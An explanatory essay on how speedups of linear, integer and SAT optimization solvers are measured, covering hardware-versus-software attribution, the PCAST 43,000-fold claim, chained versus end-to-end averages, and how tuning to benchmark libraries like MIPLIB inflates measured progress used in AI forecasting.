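# Measuring algorithmic progress on fixed benchmark problems: what optimization solvers teach machine learning

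## What does it mean to say that an algorithm got faster?

Optimization solvers are programs that find the best answer to a problem stated in mathematical form, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops or the roster that covers every shift with the fewest people. For more than thirty years, solver developers have timed new versions against older ones on standard collections of problems. They report large gains, which researchers who try to predict the course of artificial intelligence (AI) cite as evidence of how fast algorithms improve independently of hardware. But solvers are also tuned on these collections, so some of the measured gain may vanish on problems the developers have never seen.

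### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and SAT

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding numbers that minimize a cost, where the cost and all the restrictions are linear, meaning that each variable is only multiplied by a constant and added to the others. Suppose a firm must deliver 13 pallets. A large van carries 5 pallets a day and costs €40, and a small van carries 3 and costs €30. If *x* is the number of large vans and *y* the number of small ones, the problem is to minimize 40*x* + 30*y* subject to 5*x* + 3*y* ≥ 13 and *x*, *y* ≥ 0. Large vans are cheaper per pallet (€8 against €10), so if the firm can hire vans for fractions of a day, the answer is 2.6 large vans for €104. Real linear programs have the same structure but far more variables. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) gives the standard form as minimizing *c*ᵀ*x* subject to *Ax* = *b* and *x* ≥ 0,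 where *c* lists the costs, the matrix *A* holds the coefficients of the restrictions and *b* holds the amounts required.

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. If the firm can only hire vans for full days, 2.6 is no longer an option. Rounding up to 3 large vans costs €120, but 2 large vans and 1 small one carry exactly 13 pallets for €110, so rounding misses the best plan even with two variables. Whole numbers also let a modeller express yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse or run a train, as variables that can only be 0 or 1. Much of the practical use of MIP comes from such decisions.

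SAT, short for satisfiability, has no cost at all. The input is a logical formula, and the question is whether its variables can take the values true and false in such a way that the whole formula comes out true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, use a formula with three variables, which in slightly different notation reads

(*p* or *q* or *r*) and (not *p* or not *q* or not *r*) and (not *p* or *q*) and (*q* or *r*).

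Setting *p* and *q* to true and *r* to false makes every bracket true, so the formula is satisfiable. Three variables allow only eight combinations, which a person can check by hand, but the number doubles with each additional variable. Engineers use SAT to verify computer chips, among other things. They write a formula that is true exactly when the chip makes a certain error, so proving that nothing satisfies the formula proves that the error cannot happen.

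### What a solver does

"Choose vans to deliver pallets" describes a family of problems, and filling in all the numbers gives one of them, called an instance. A solver is a program that takes any instance of a problem class, such as LP or SAT, and returns a proven answer. For a MIP that means a plan and a guarantee that no cheaper plan exists, and for SAT it means either a satisfying assignment or a proof that there is none. Because the answers are proven, two solvers that both finish have delivered the same thing, and it is reasonable to compare them by running time. This needs a small qualification for LP and MIP, because virtually all MIP solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept tiny errors, as Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) point out in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. Their own program, SCIP, now also has an exact mode that can write its proof to a file for other programs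 to check.

Most MIP solvers are based on a method called branch and bound, which we can follow step by step on the van problem. The solver first relaxes the instance, meaning it drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. This gives 2.6 large vans and €104. No whole-number plan can cost less, because the relaxed problem allows all of those plans and others. Since a plan can't use 2.6 vans, the solver splits the instance into one part with at most 2 large vans and another with at least 3, which together include every whole-number plan. Relaxing the first part gives 2 large vans and 1 small one for €110. This is a whole-number plan, so it is the cheapest in that part, and the solver keeps it as the best so far. Relaxing the second part gives €120, so every plan there costs at least that much, and the solver discards the part without examining its plans one by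 one. The €110 plan is therefore optimal.

In a large instance, the number of parts can double with each level of splitting. Whether the solver finishes in a second or a year depends on how early it can discard parts, so much of the work on MIP software aims to discard them sooner. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional answers such as 2.6 without removing any whole-number plan, which gives the relaxation a higher bound. Presolving shrinks the instance before the search begins, and heuristics look for a good plan early so that the solver can discard parts that cannot beat it. SAT solvers also search by splitting. They guess a value for one variable, follow the consequences, and back up when they reach a contradiction. Modern SAT solvers turn each contradiction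 into a new clause, which prevents the search from repeating the same mistake.

### Why nobody can calculate the speed in advance

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the most steps it can need on an input of a given size. For solvers, this is a poor guide to actual running time. The classic example is the simplex method for linear programs, which moves from corner to corner of the region of permissible answers, improving the answer as it goes. Wright recalls that from its invention in the 1940s, the method in practice needed at most a modest multiple of the number of variables in steps. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed instances on which the original version needs exponentially many. The ellipsoid method of 1979 has a far better worst case, with a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance. Yet in practice it was so much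 slower than simplex that it had almost no effect on how people solve linear programs.

Theorists have tried for decades to explain why solvers are faster in practice than worst-case analysis suggests. One approach averages over random instances, but real linear programs do not resemble random ones. Another, smoothed analysis, adds a little random noise to every number in an instance and shows that the simplex method is then fast on average. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, object that in most practical linear programs fewer than 0.1 per cent of the matrix entries are nonzero, whereas the noise fills in all of them. They prove a polynomial bound from assumptions based on the code and manuals of real solvers. This explains better why simplex is fast, but it still cannot be used to predict that version 10 of a program will be twice as fast as version 9. The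 theory helps even less for MIP and SAT, because every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case, yet solvers handle many large instances from industry. Hooker (1994) concluded in *Needed* that the study of algorithms should become an empirical science as well as a deductive one.

*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* opens by noting that for almost any two algorithms, each beats the other on some inputs. So a claim that one solver is faster than another is a claim about some set of instances. In practice the set is usually a benchmark library, a fixed, published collection on which anyone can compare solvers. Wright mentions the "netlib" collection of linear programs, which was influential in the early days of a rival family of LP methods. For MIP the standard is MIPLIB. *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath, 2021) describes its sixth edition, which has 1,065 instances,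 240 of them selected for timing solvers.

A benchmark library makes results from different laboratories comparable and lets sceptics repeat them, but its problems are not a random sample. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, complained that realistic test problems are hard to assemble, and Huang and colleagues concede that the benchmarks cover only a small fraction of real-world optimization problems. There is also no list of all real problems to sample from, since many belong to companies that have no reason to publish their data.

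### Separating software from hardware

A 2020 program on a 2020 computer will beat a 2000 program on a 2000 computer partly because the algorithms improved and partly because the hardware did. To measure the algorithmic speedup, researchers usually run both programs on the same machine and divide the old running time by the new one. If the old program takes 300 seconds on an instance and the new one takes 30, the speedup is 10. To measure the hardware gain, they run one unchanged program on both an old and a new machine. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of comparison.

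However, the two gains cannot be cleanly separated. Koch and colleagues note that old programs cannot fully use the features of modern processors, such as several cores working in parallel, and new programs often will not run on old machines. An invented example shows how this affects the calculation.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 6,000 s | 300 s |
| New program | 1,200 s | 30 s |

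The running time fell from 6,000 seconds to 30, a total speedup of 200. On the new computer the software speedup is 10, which leaves a factor of 20 for the hardware. On the old computer the software speedup is only 5, which leaves 40. Both splits are correct. They differ because the new program contains code that helps only on the new machine, and it is a matter of convention whether the programmers or the chip designers get the credit for that. Most comparisons use a recent machine, which tends to give the programmers more credit. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared new solvers on a computer from 1999 with old solvers on a computer from 2019. They, too, grant that no experiment can separate the two influences entirely.

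### Known problems and fresh ones

Even with the hardware fixed, the speedup on a benchmark library can differ from the speedup on other problems. Write *T*(old, *i*) and *T*(new, *i*) for the times that the two programs need on instance *i*. The speedup on the library is some average of the ratio *T*(old, *i*) / *T*(new, *i*) over its instances. General progress is the same average over fresh instances, meaning problems of the same kind that the developers had not seen when they wrote the program. The fair test is next year's rosters and delivery plans from the same sorts of users who supplied this year's, not every conceivable input. Instances don't stay fresh, because developers can study them as soon as someone publishes them. This is one reason why the SAT competitions, the field's regular public contests, ask entrants to submit new instances along with their solvers. *SAT Competition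 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) explains this rule.

A known set of problems is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a recent code change broke something, but a forecast is about problems that nobody has posed yet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) groups linear programming and SAT solving with game playing and deep learning, as fields where better algorithms have often been worth a doubling of computing power every one or two years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also draws on commercial solver releases, which people can compare "with hardware held fixed". Both papers use solver gains as a sign of what research on algorithms can achieve in general, which is sound only to the extent that the gains carry over to new problems.

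Inflation by a given factor distorts a forecast less when the total speedup is large. Suppose a benchmark library shows a 1,024-fold speedup over ten years, but a factor of 2 would disappear on fresh instances. The general speedup is then 512-fold, which is nine doublings instead of ten, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to a little over 13. If the library showed only an 8-fold speedup, losing the same factor of 2 would leave two doublings instead of three, and the doubling time would rise from 40 months to 60.

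Four things can make the two quantities differ. The most familiar is tuning. A developer who tries many settings and keeps whichever runs fastest on the library will keep some that help only on those instances. The old program has usually been tuned too, so only any extra tuning the new program received inflates the speedup.

A solver can appear to get faster by luck. A change that should be irrelevant, such as reordering the constraints, can send the solver down a different search path and make it much faster or slower. For this reason, Hojny and colleagues solve every MIP instance three times, each with a different random seed. A developer who tests many small changes and keeps the ones that look good will also keep some that were only lucky.

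The measured speedup also depends on which instances are counted and on the time limit. Easy instances leave little room for improvement, so dropping more of them raises the speedup, as Koch and colleagues observe. If the old program is stopped unfinished after an hour, its time is recorded as one hour, even if it would have needed a month.

The last is the averaging rule. If the running time falls from 100 seconds to 1 on one instance and stays at 1,000 on another, the ordinary average of the two speedups, 100 and 1, is 50.5. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 10. The ratio of the total times, 1,100 seconds to 1,001, is 1.1. Solver developers mostly prefer geometric means. Hojny and colleagues add one second to every running time before taking the geometric mean and subtract it afterwards, so that instances that take a few hundredths of a second do not dominate the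 result.

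## How much faster have linear and integer programming solvers become?

Most of the published speedups come from people who build or sell solvers. The best-known series is by Robert Bixby, a mathematician who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two of the leading commercial solvers. Vendors can measure progress more easily than university researchers because they still have the source code of old versions, can recompile it for a new machine, and own large private collections of customers' instances. They also profit from impressive results. To compare solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020, Koch and colleagues depended on vendors for the old programs, which failed to run on one of the team's newer computers. Even this team included an employee of FICO, which sells the solver Xpress.

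### Linear programs

In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the simplex method, specialists generally thought that LP software had matured and that further gains would come only from faster machines (Bixby, 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*). In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method with a good worst-case bound that, unlike the ellipsoid method, also worked in practice. It led to barrier methods, which move through the interior of the region of permissible answers instead of from corner to corner as the simplex method does. The competition also prompted developers to improve the simplex method by finding better rules for choosing the next corner and speeding up the linear algebra for matrices that consist mostly of zeros.

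Bixby ran CPLEX versions from 1988 to 2004 on a set of linear programs. The software alone became about 3,300 times faster. Computers became about 1,600 times faster over the same years, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million times. For each instance he ran the barrier method and two variants of simplex, and counted only the fastest of the three. He grants that this choice is debatable, since a user who doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest must either guess or run all three.

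The gains varied with problem size and over time. Koch and colleagues summarize a 2002 study by Bixby in which the geometric mean speedup between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3 over 677 instances, but exceeded 20 on those with more than 500,000 constraints. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had not improved in any way that mattered since 2004.

Koch and colleagues nevertheless find that LP solvers became about nine times faster between 2001 and 2020. The two findings can be reconciled. The 2020 solvers could use eight processor cores, which help barrier methods a lot and simplex very little. Koch and colleagues also remark that the fastest available option improved even though a given algorithm in a given solver often did not.

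### The 43,000-fold claim

The most famous number in this field comes from a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of senior scientists who advise the US president. In an example supplied by Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, a single production-planning linear program that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. The panel credited a factor of 1,000 of this 43-million-fold improvement to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms. The New York Times reported the claim, and UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a post by the University of Washington's computer science department, relays the newspaper's quote from Ed Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report. He said that better algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's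 Law look trivial". Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The measurement behind the example comes from Bixby's lecture slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015). The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002, Bixby started solving it with CPLEX 1.0, the 1988 version, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The run took 29.8 days. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, solved the same model in 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, solved it in 59.1 seconds. The ratio of the longest time to the shortest is about 43,500.

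The software factor was measured on one machine, but the 82 years were not measured and match 29.8 days multiplied by the assumed hardware factor of 1,000, which is 81.6 years. According to the slides, the algorithm is the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The whole 43,500-fold gain came from implementing an old method better, so a count of new algorithms would not include it.

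CPLEX's gain on this model was also unusually large, about 13 times Bixby's own average of 3,300 for LP between 1988 and 2004. Speedups vary widely between MIP instances too. Koch and colleagues ran nine of them with old solvers on a Pentium III and new solvers on a modern processor, and the total speedup, hardware included, ranged from 33 on nw04 to 43,725 on neos-1171737. If the President's advisers had picked nw04, a hardware factor of 20 would have left less than a factor of 2 for the algorithms.

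Thompson and Sherry (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object to a different step in the argument. The PCAST report made a statement about "many areas" of computing but supported it with data on linear solvers, "just a single example" that nobody had shown to be typical. (The report also cites a factor of 30,000 for MIP, but that figure is also for optimization solvers and again goes back to CPLEX.) Thompson and Sherry collected 113 families of algorithms, each containing all algorithms for the same problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent had gained at least as much as users gained from hardware.

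This is good evidence against treating LP as representative. It is weaker evidence that the PCAST panel was wrong about software in general, because Thompson and Sherry count an improvement only when the worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with problem size. By that standard, the 43,500-fold faster simplex code does not count. Their survey therefore misses the kind of progress that the solver studies measure, and other fields may have made much more of it than textbooks record.

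### Integer programs

According to Bixby, the methods in commercial MIP solvers stayed essentially the same from the early 1970s to the late 1990s, and the solvers got faster only because computers and LP algorithms did. Meanwhile, mathematicians published some thirty years of theory on cutting planes and related ideas, but almost none of it reached commercial solvers. In 1998 the CPLEX developers went through this backlog systematically. The resulting version 6.5 was more than 10 times faster than version 6.0, by far the largest gain of any release.

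On a supply-chain instance in Bixby (2017), a later version of the lecture slides, CPLEX 5.0 (1997) split the problem into 489,870 subproblems before it could prove that it had the best plan. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) needed 12. This count does not depend on the speed of the computer. It fell because cutting planes tightened the relaxation before the splitting started.

Several studies have estimated the average speedup. Koch and colleagues describe three that use only CPLEX, by Bixby and co-workers (2004), Andrea Lodi (2010), and Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling (2013). Another comparison uses the 87 instances of the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set. In December 2018, the committee for the next edition of MIPLIB compared the newest versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress with those of April 2011, using whichever of the three was fastest on each instance. The table lists these results along with the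 LP figures. The last column spreads each speedup evenly over its period.

| Study | Programs compared | Instances | Time limit | Software speedup | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, 2002 (LP) | CPLEX, 1997 to 2001 | 677 | – | 2.3 | 23% |
| Bixby (LP) | CPLEX, 1988 to 2004 | – | – | 3,300 | 66% |
| Bixby and co-workers, 2004 (MIP) | CPLEX 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 | – | about 12 | 64% |
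| Lodi, 2010 (MIP) | CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 | 30,000 s | 67.9 | 30% |
| Bixby (MIP) | CPLEX 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,892 | 30,000 s | over 29,000 | 90% |
| Achterberg and Wunderling, 2013 (MIP) | CPLEX 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 | 10,000 s | 4.71 | 17% |
| MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set (MIP) | fastest of three solvers, 2011 to 2018 | 87 | – | 2.70 | 14% |
| Koch and colleagues (LP) | fastest of several solvers, about 2001 to 2020 | 56 | 24 h | 9 | 12% |
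| Koch and colleagues (MIP) | fastest of several solvers, about 2001 to 2020 | 105 | 24 h | 50 | 22% |

The instances differ from row to row, so small differences in the last column mean little. Gains were 23 to 90 per cent a year in periods that include the 1990s, and 12 to 22 per cent in periods that start later. For LP, the average doubling time was about 16 months between 1988 and 2004 and more than six years between 2001 and 2020. The assumption that algorithms in such fields double in speed every one or two years therefore fits the first of these periods but not the second.

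The committee put the rate in the MIPLIB row at roughly 16 per cent a year, but a speedup of 2.70 over seven years and eight months works out at 14 per cent. The committee also computed the speedup for the slowest solver on each instance, which was 3.62, or 18 per cent a year, so the 16 per cent figure lies between the two rates.

### Why the same versions gave both 67.9 and 29,000

Two rows of the table compare the same versions of CPLEX, but their speedups differ by a factor of more than 400. They appear to use the same runs, or nearly the same. Both have a time limit of 30,000 seconds. Lodi counted solved instances out of 1,852, and Bixby's slides give the same size for his test set, although his article gives 1,892. The difference must therefore come mostly from how the speedups were calculated.

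Bixby recompiled all twelve CPLEX versions in late 2007, ran them on identical machines, and compared each version with the next. For each pair, he took the instances that at least one of the two versions had solved and divided the older version's time by the newer one's, entering the time limit if a version had not finished. He took the geometric mean of the ratios for each pair and multiplied the eleven means together, which gave a chained speedup of 29,530. Lodi's 67.9 is an end-to-end speedup, which compares the oldest version directly with the newest.

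No end-to-end comparison could have produced a speedup of 29,530 in this test. With a limit of 30,000 seconds, the measured speedup on an instance that the new version solves in one second is at most 30,000. To average 29,530, almost every instance would have had to go from unsolved to solved within about a second. But CPLEX 11.0 solved only 67.1 per cent of the 1,852 instances within the limit, and CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0 per cent.

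The problem is that Bixby's set of instances changes at every step. If all comparisons used the same instances, multiplying the geometric mean speedups of the steps would give the same result as comparing the first and last versions directly, because the times of the intermediate versions would cancel, even when some of them are time limits. An invented example with three versions, two instances and a limit of 10,000 seconds shows the effect of changing the set.

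| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance P | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Instance Q | unsolved at 10,000 s | unsolved at 10,000 s | 100 s |

Between versions 1 and 2, only P counts, because neither version solved Q, and the speedup is 100. Between versions 2 and 3, both instances count. P's solve time did not change and Q's fell from 10,000 seconds to 100, so the ratios are 1 and 100 and their geometric mean is 10. The chained speedup is therefore 100 × 10 = 1,000. A direct comparison of versions 1 and 3 gives a recorded speedup of 100 on both instances, so the end-to-end speedup is 100, one tenth of the chained result.

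Which figure is right depends on how long version 1 would have taken on Q, which the test did not measure. If version 1 would have needed a million seconds and version 2 just over 10,000, then P became 100 times faster overall and Q 10,000 times, so the true geometric mean is 1,000 and the chained figure is correct. If both versions would have needed just over 10,000 seconds, the true mean is 100 and the end-to-end figure is correct. Chaining assumes that the instances no version could yet solve were speeding up as much as the others, while the end-to-end comparison does not count speedups beyond the time limit.

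There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. An instance enters Bixby's chain when some version first solves it, which is often the step with its largest speedup, and earlier steps in which it stayed unsolved are not counted. This raises the chained figure. Lodi's mean, however, seems to include many instances that neither version solved. CPLEX 11.0 solved about 1,243 of the 1,852. If the 1,734 instances in Lodi's average come from the same set, and the new version solved everything the old one did, then about 490 of them stayed unsolved and entered the average with a ratio of 1. Leaving them out would raise the speedup from 67.9 to about 360. That would still be about 80 times smaller than 29,530, and it would not account for the time CPLEX 1.2 would have needed beyond the limit.

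Bixby calls his number a "projected" improvement, but others dropped that qualification when they repeated the figure. The PCAST report cites a factor of roughly 30,000 for MIP without explaining how it was computed. In *MIPLIB 2010*, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010) extend the series to CPLEX 12.2 and report a purely algorithmic speedup of 55,000 on 1,852 instances. Combining this with hardware gains, they say that solving MIPs became "something like 100 million times faster" in 20 years. The 55,000 was probably also computed by multiplying the speedups between successive versions, with a few more versions included.

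After Bixby moved to Gurobi, he extended the chain. Tests on public benchmarks in 2009 showed that Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11.0, so he multiplied the 29,530 by the speedups of later Gurobi versions. By 2017 his total speedup since 1991 had passed 1.3 million. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a 2019 history of the public benchmarks he maintains at Arizona State University, Mittelmann put the historic speedup for MIP at one trillion, which makes sense only if it includes hardware gains.

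The version-to-version speedups behind such totals vary from one measurement to another. Bixby reported the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 5.0 as a factor of 16.2 in 2012, 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in 2017. The two versions had not changed, so the difference must come from the test instances, the machines or the way the test was run. Combining the 2012 figure with the later gains measured in 2017 gives a speedup of about 77 from Gurobi 1.0 to Gurobi 7.0, while Bixby's 2017 slides give 43.2.

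In his 2017 slides, Bixby compares solving a MIP with current software on a 1991 computer to solving it with 1991 software on a current computer, and concludes that the current software wins by a factor of about 300. This follows from the chained total. Lodi's end-to-end figure of 67.9 suggests that the current computer would win instead. Bixby estimates that computers sped up by a factor of 1,600 over a period of the same length, 1988 to 2004, which is more than 20 times larger than 67.9 and more than four times larger than 360. The truth is probably between the chained and end-to-end figures, but that range is so wide that we can't tell from these runs whether software or hardware contributed more to MIP solving in the 1990s and early 2000s.

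### The best solver of the day

Koch and colleagues compared old and new programs directly instead of using the chain. They allowed each program up to 24 hours and based the headline speedup on the instances that both sides could solve. They also compared virtual best solvers rather than versions of one product. A virtual best solver is an imaginary program that picks, for every instance, the fastest real solver available at the time.

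The idea makes sense because solvers have different strengths. Suppose solver A needs 10 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, and solver B has the opposite times. Each has a geometric mean of 100 seconds, but the virtual best solver takes 10 seconds on both. When the MIPLIB 2010 tests began, the three main commercial solvers had almost the same average speed, but on single instances the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Koch and colleagues report in their slides that on the MIPLIB 2017 instances, the virtual best solver finishes more instances in two seconds than the virtual worst solver does in four hours. A company needs licences for several solvers to get the virtual best performance, which it can do by running them side by side.

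For MIP, the old virtual solver consisted of CPLEX 7.0 from 2000 and Xpress 14.10 from 2002, and the new one of CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11 from 2019 and 2020. The shifted geometric mean speedup was about 50. For LP, with MOSEK added on both sides and the Chinese solver COPT on the new side, it was about nine. The hardware factor comes from timing a special simplex routine for network problems in CPLEX, which took the same number of steps in versions 7.0 and 12.10 and so had presumably not changed. On 16 network instances, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a 2019-era Intel i7, a factor of about 20. Hardware and software together made LP about 180 times faster and MIP about 1,000 times faster. The hardware factor is uncertain, since keeping the other cores of the i7 busy doubled the running time and cut the factor to about 10.

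The software factor includes some gains that one might not call algorithmic, since the new MIP solvers could use eight cores and the old ones only one. Each of the three new programs ran once with one thread and once with eight, so the new virtual solver kept the best of six attempts and the old one the best of two. This helps the new solver even when the extra attempts are merely lucky. Multiplying the Achterberg and Wunderling result (4.71 up to 2012) by the MIPLIB result (2.70 from 2011 to 2018) gives a chained estimate of about 13. Adding four more years at 17 per cent a year brings it to about 24, half of what Koch and colleagues found for roughly the same two decades. Different instances may account for some of the gap. Koch and colleagues also used the public MIPLIB collections, on which they acknowledge developers had done considerable tuning.

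### Since 2020

Solver developers have kept reporting gains. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (2025) describes problems that solvers could not solve a decade ago and now solve within seconds. A typical instance has gained far less. Koch and colleagues measured software speedups of 22 per cent a year up to 2020, which compounds to a factor of about seven over ten years. They observed that each new idea helps a smaller share of instances than earlier ideas did, but that every release still brought significant improvements.

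The bigger change is in LP and comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used them. GPUs work best on matrices full of nonzero numbers, whereas solvers mostly work on matrices whose entries are almost all zero. By 2026, Huang and colleagues counted GPU acceleration among the main recent developments in the field.

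A different kind of algorithm made this possible. Simplex and barrier methods solve systems of linear equations at every step, which is hard to divide among thousands of small processors. First-order methods instead repeatedly multiply the constraint matrix by a vector, which a GPU does quickly even when the matrix is sparse, and approach the optimum over many steps that each take little computation.

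GPU methods make it even harder to separate software from hardware, and they may also return different answers. A first-order method usually stops at a rougher approximation than simplex, and its answer need not lie at a corner of the feasible region. Branch and bound needs a corner because the simplex method restarts from it after each split. Barrier answers need not lie at a corner either, so a final step called crossover moves them to one. Bixby included crossover in all his barrier times. Crossover is essentially a simplex calculation that runs on one core, so its share of the total time grows as the rest of the method gets faster. A GPU speedup that leaves out crossover can therefore be much larger than the one a MIP user would see.

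## How much of a speedup can come from tuning to known problems?

Few people in the field deny that solver developers tune their programs on public problem libraries, a practice called instance tuning. Experiments with MIP solvers suggest that tuning can make a solver two or three times faster on a library such as MIPLIB. That is small compared with a 50-fold speedup over twenty years, but over some shorter periods the entire measured speedup was no larger.

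### How a solver becomes tuned

A MIP solver has to make many decisions, such as how many rounds of cutting planes to add, how much time to spend on heuristics, and which variable to split on next. Users can change many of these settings, but most keep the defaults. To pick the defaults, developers time the solver on test instances and keep the values that do best. Hooker remarked in 1995 that no developer sees any reason to choose defaults that perform badly on the accepted benchmark problems. Good defaults also help customers if the test instances resemble the problems they solve.

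Many solver defaults are rules that choose settings based on the instance. In the talk *Gurobi Performance on OET Benchmarks*, Miltenberger, Gurobi's manager of optimization support, notes that the default values often let the solver choose according to the model. A hypothetical rule might skip one presolving step whenever more than half of the constraints have a certain form. According to Koch and colleagues, most new MIP methods since 2001 either exploit special structure or fix a weakness on one class of problems.

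Rules of this kind can raise a benchmark score a lot while helping few users. Suppose a rule makes 5 of the 240 MIPLIB benchmark instances 100 times faster and doesn't affect the rest. The geometric mean speedup is 100^(5/240), or about 1.10, a gain of 10 per cent. If only one new instance in a thousand has the structure that triggers the rule, the gain on new instances is about half a per cent. Seven such rules, each speeding up a different five instances, would nearly double the measured speed but add only about 3 per cent on new problems.

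Tuning also happens unintentionally. Developers try a new feature on the library and keep it only if the average time falls. A feature that makes the solver 3 per cent faster on the library passes this test even if it makes the solver slower on everything else. Hooker described the same selection across the field, where researchers publish methods that do well on the standard problems and abandon methods whose strengths lie elsewhere, until "problems begin to design algorithms". Koch and colleagues added in *MIPLIB 2010* that developers tend to tune for models that solvers can already handle, because practitioners experiment with those models.

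Finally, a computer can search for good settings. *ParamILS*, an influential program, changes one setting at a time, times the solver on training instances, and keeps the changes that help. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Automated Configuration of Mixed Integer Programming Solvers*, used it to substantially improve CPLEX, Gurobi and the free solver lpsolve. More recent systems use language models. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built an agent that reads the log of each solver run, forms a hypothesis about what is slow, changes a few settings and tests the hypothesis on the next run. Such searches cost little compared with a programmer's time, so they make it easier to tune a solver to any fixed collection of instances.

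### The tuning factor

The size of the distortion depends on how much each of the two solvers has been tuned. Let *K*(*s*) be the average time that solver *s* needs on the known instances, and *F*(*s*) its average time on fresh instances that are equally hard, meaning that a solver tuned to neither set would need the same average time on both. The tuning factor of the solver is

*k*(*s*) = *F*(*s*) / *K*(*s*).

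A solver with *k* = 1 is as fast on fresh problems as on known ones, and a solver with *k* = 2 takes twice as long on fresh ones. The measured speedup is *K*(old) / *K*(new) and the general speedup is *F*(old) / *F*(new). Replacing each *F* by *k* times *K* gives the relation between them:

measured speedup = general speedup × *k*(new) / *k*(old).

An invented example shows the case in which only the new solver is tuned.

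| | Known instances | Fresh instances | Tuning factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solver | 600 s | 600 s | 1 |
| New solver | 30 s | 60 s | 2 |

The measured speedup is 20 and the general speedup is 10. If the old solver also had a tuning factor of 2, it would need 1,200 seconds on the fresh instances, and the speedup would be 20 on both sets. When both solvers are tuned equally, the measured speedup equals the general speedup, however strong the tuning is. If the old solver was tuned more than the new one, progress looks smaller than it was. This can happen when researchers compare solvers on a very old library that today's developers no longer use.

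A comparison is most likely to overstate the new solver's speedup when it uses a library released after the old solver. The old solver's developers could not have tuned it to those instances, so *k*(old) is close to 1, while the new solver's developers may have worked with them for years.

Multiplying the speedups of successive releases can also compound the effect of tuning. If every step uses the same library, the intermediate tuning factors cancel and only those of the first and last releases matter, but they do not cancel if the library changes between steps. If each of ten releases were tuned 10 per cent more than its predecessor to the library of the day, the product would be inflated by a factor of 2.6.

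A benchmark table can't show how much of a speedup came from tuning, because it contains no fresh instances. Even when a solver is slower on fresh instances, it is hard to tell whether it was tuned to the old ones or the fresh ones are harder. Researchers have studied the effect by deliberately tuning a solver to see how much it gains, and by testing solvers on instances that their developers could not have prepared for.

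### Tuning one solver on purpose

*MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023) reports the most striking experiment of the first type. The developers of MindOpt, Alibaba's solver, built an add-on that chooses settings for IBM's CPLEX. They left CPLEX 12.9, released in March 2019, unchanged and gave it separate settings for each instance of three public benchmarks. The solve times below are shifted geometric means, with unsolved instances counted at the time limit.

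| Benchmark | Instances | Default time | Adapted time | Solved, default | Solved, adapted | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPLIB 2017 | 240 | 163 s | 59.6 s | 214 | 232 | 2.7 |
| "Slightly pathological" MIPs | 45 | 233 s | 76.8 s | 40 | 45 | 3.0 |
| MIPs with no feasible answer | 32 | 20 s | 5.6 s | 26 | 31 | 3.6 |

With these settings, the 2019 version of CPLEX was faster on MIPLIB 2017 than any solver in Mittelmann's public table of December 2023, which Gurobi led with 72.1 seconds and 229 solved instances. A forecaster who saw only the averages would have concluded that CPLEX had made more than four years of progress, although its code had not changed.

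The published list of changes behind this gain covers 47 settings, down to the number of processor threads, and many instances have their own combination. Before tuning, CPLEX could not solve fhnw-binpack4-48 in two hours. With the special settings, it took 2.65 seconds. CPLEX also went from failing to solve neos-3046615-murg to solving it in 0.85 seconds, but this also required a special starting procedure for that one instance. However, the special settings made traininstance6 34 times slower, increasing its time from 5.49 seconds to 188. For control30-5-10-4, the list shows no changed setting, yet the time fell from 4.53 seconds to 0.13, so the published settings cannot explain all of the gain.

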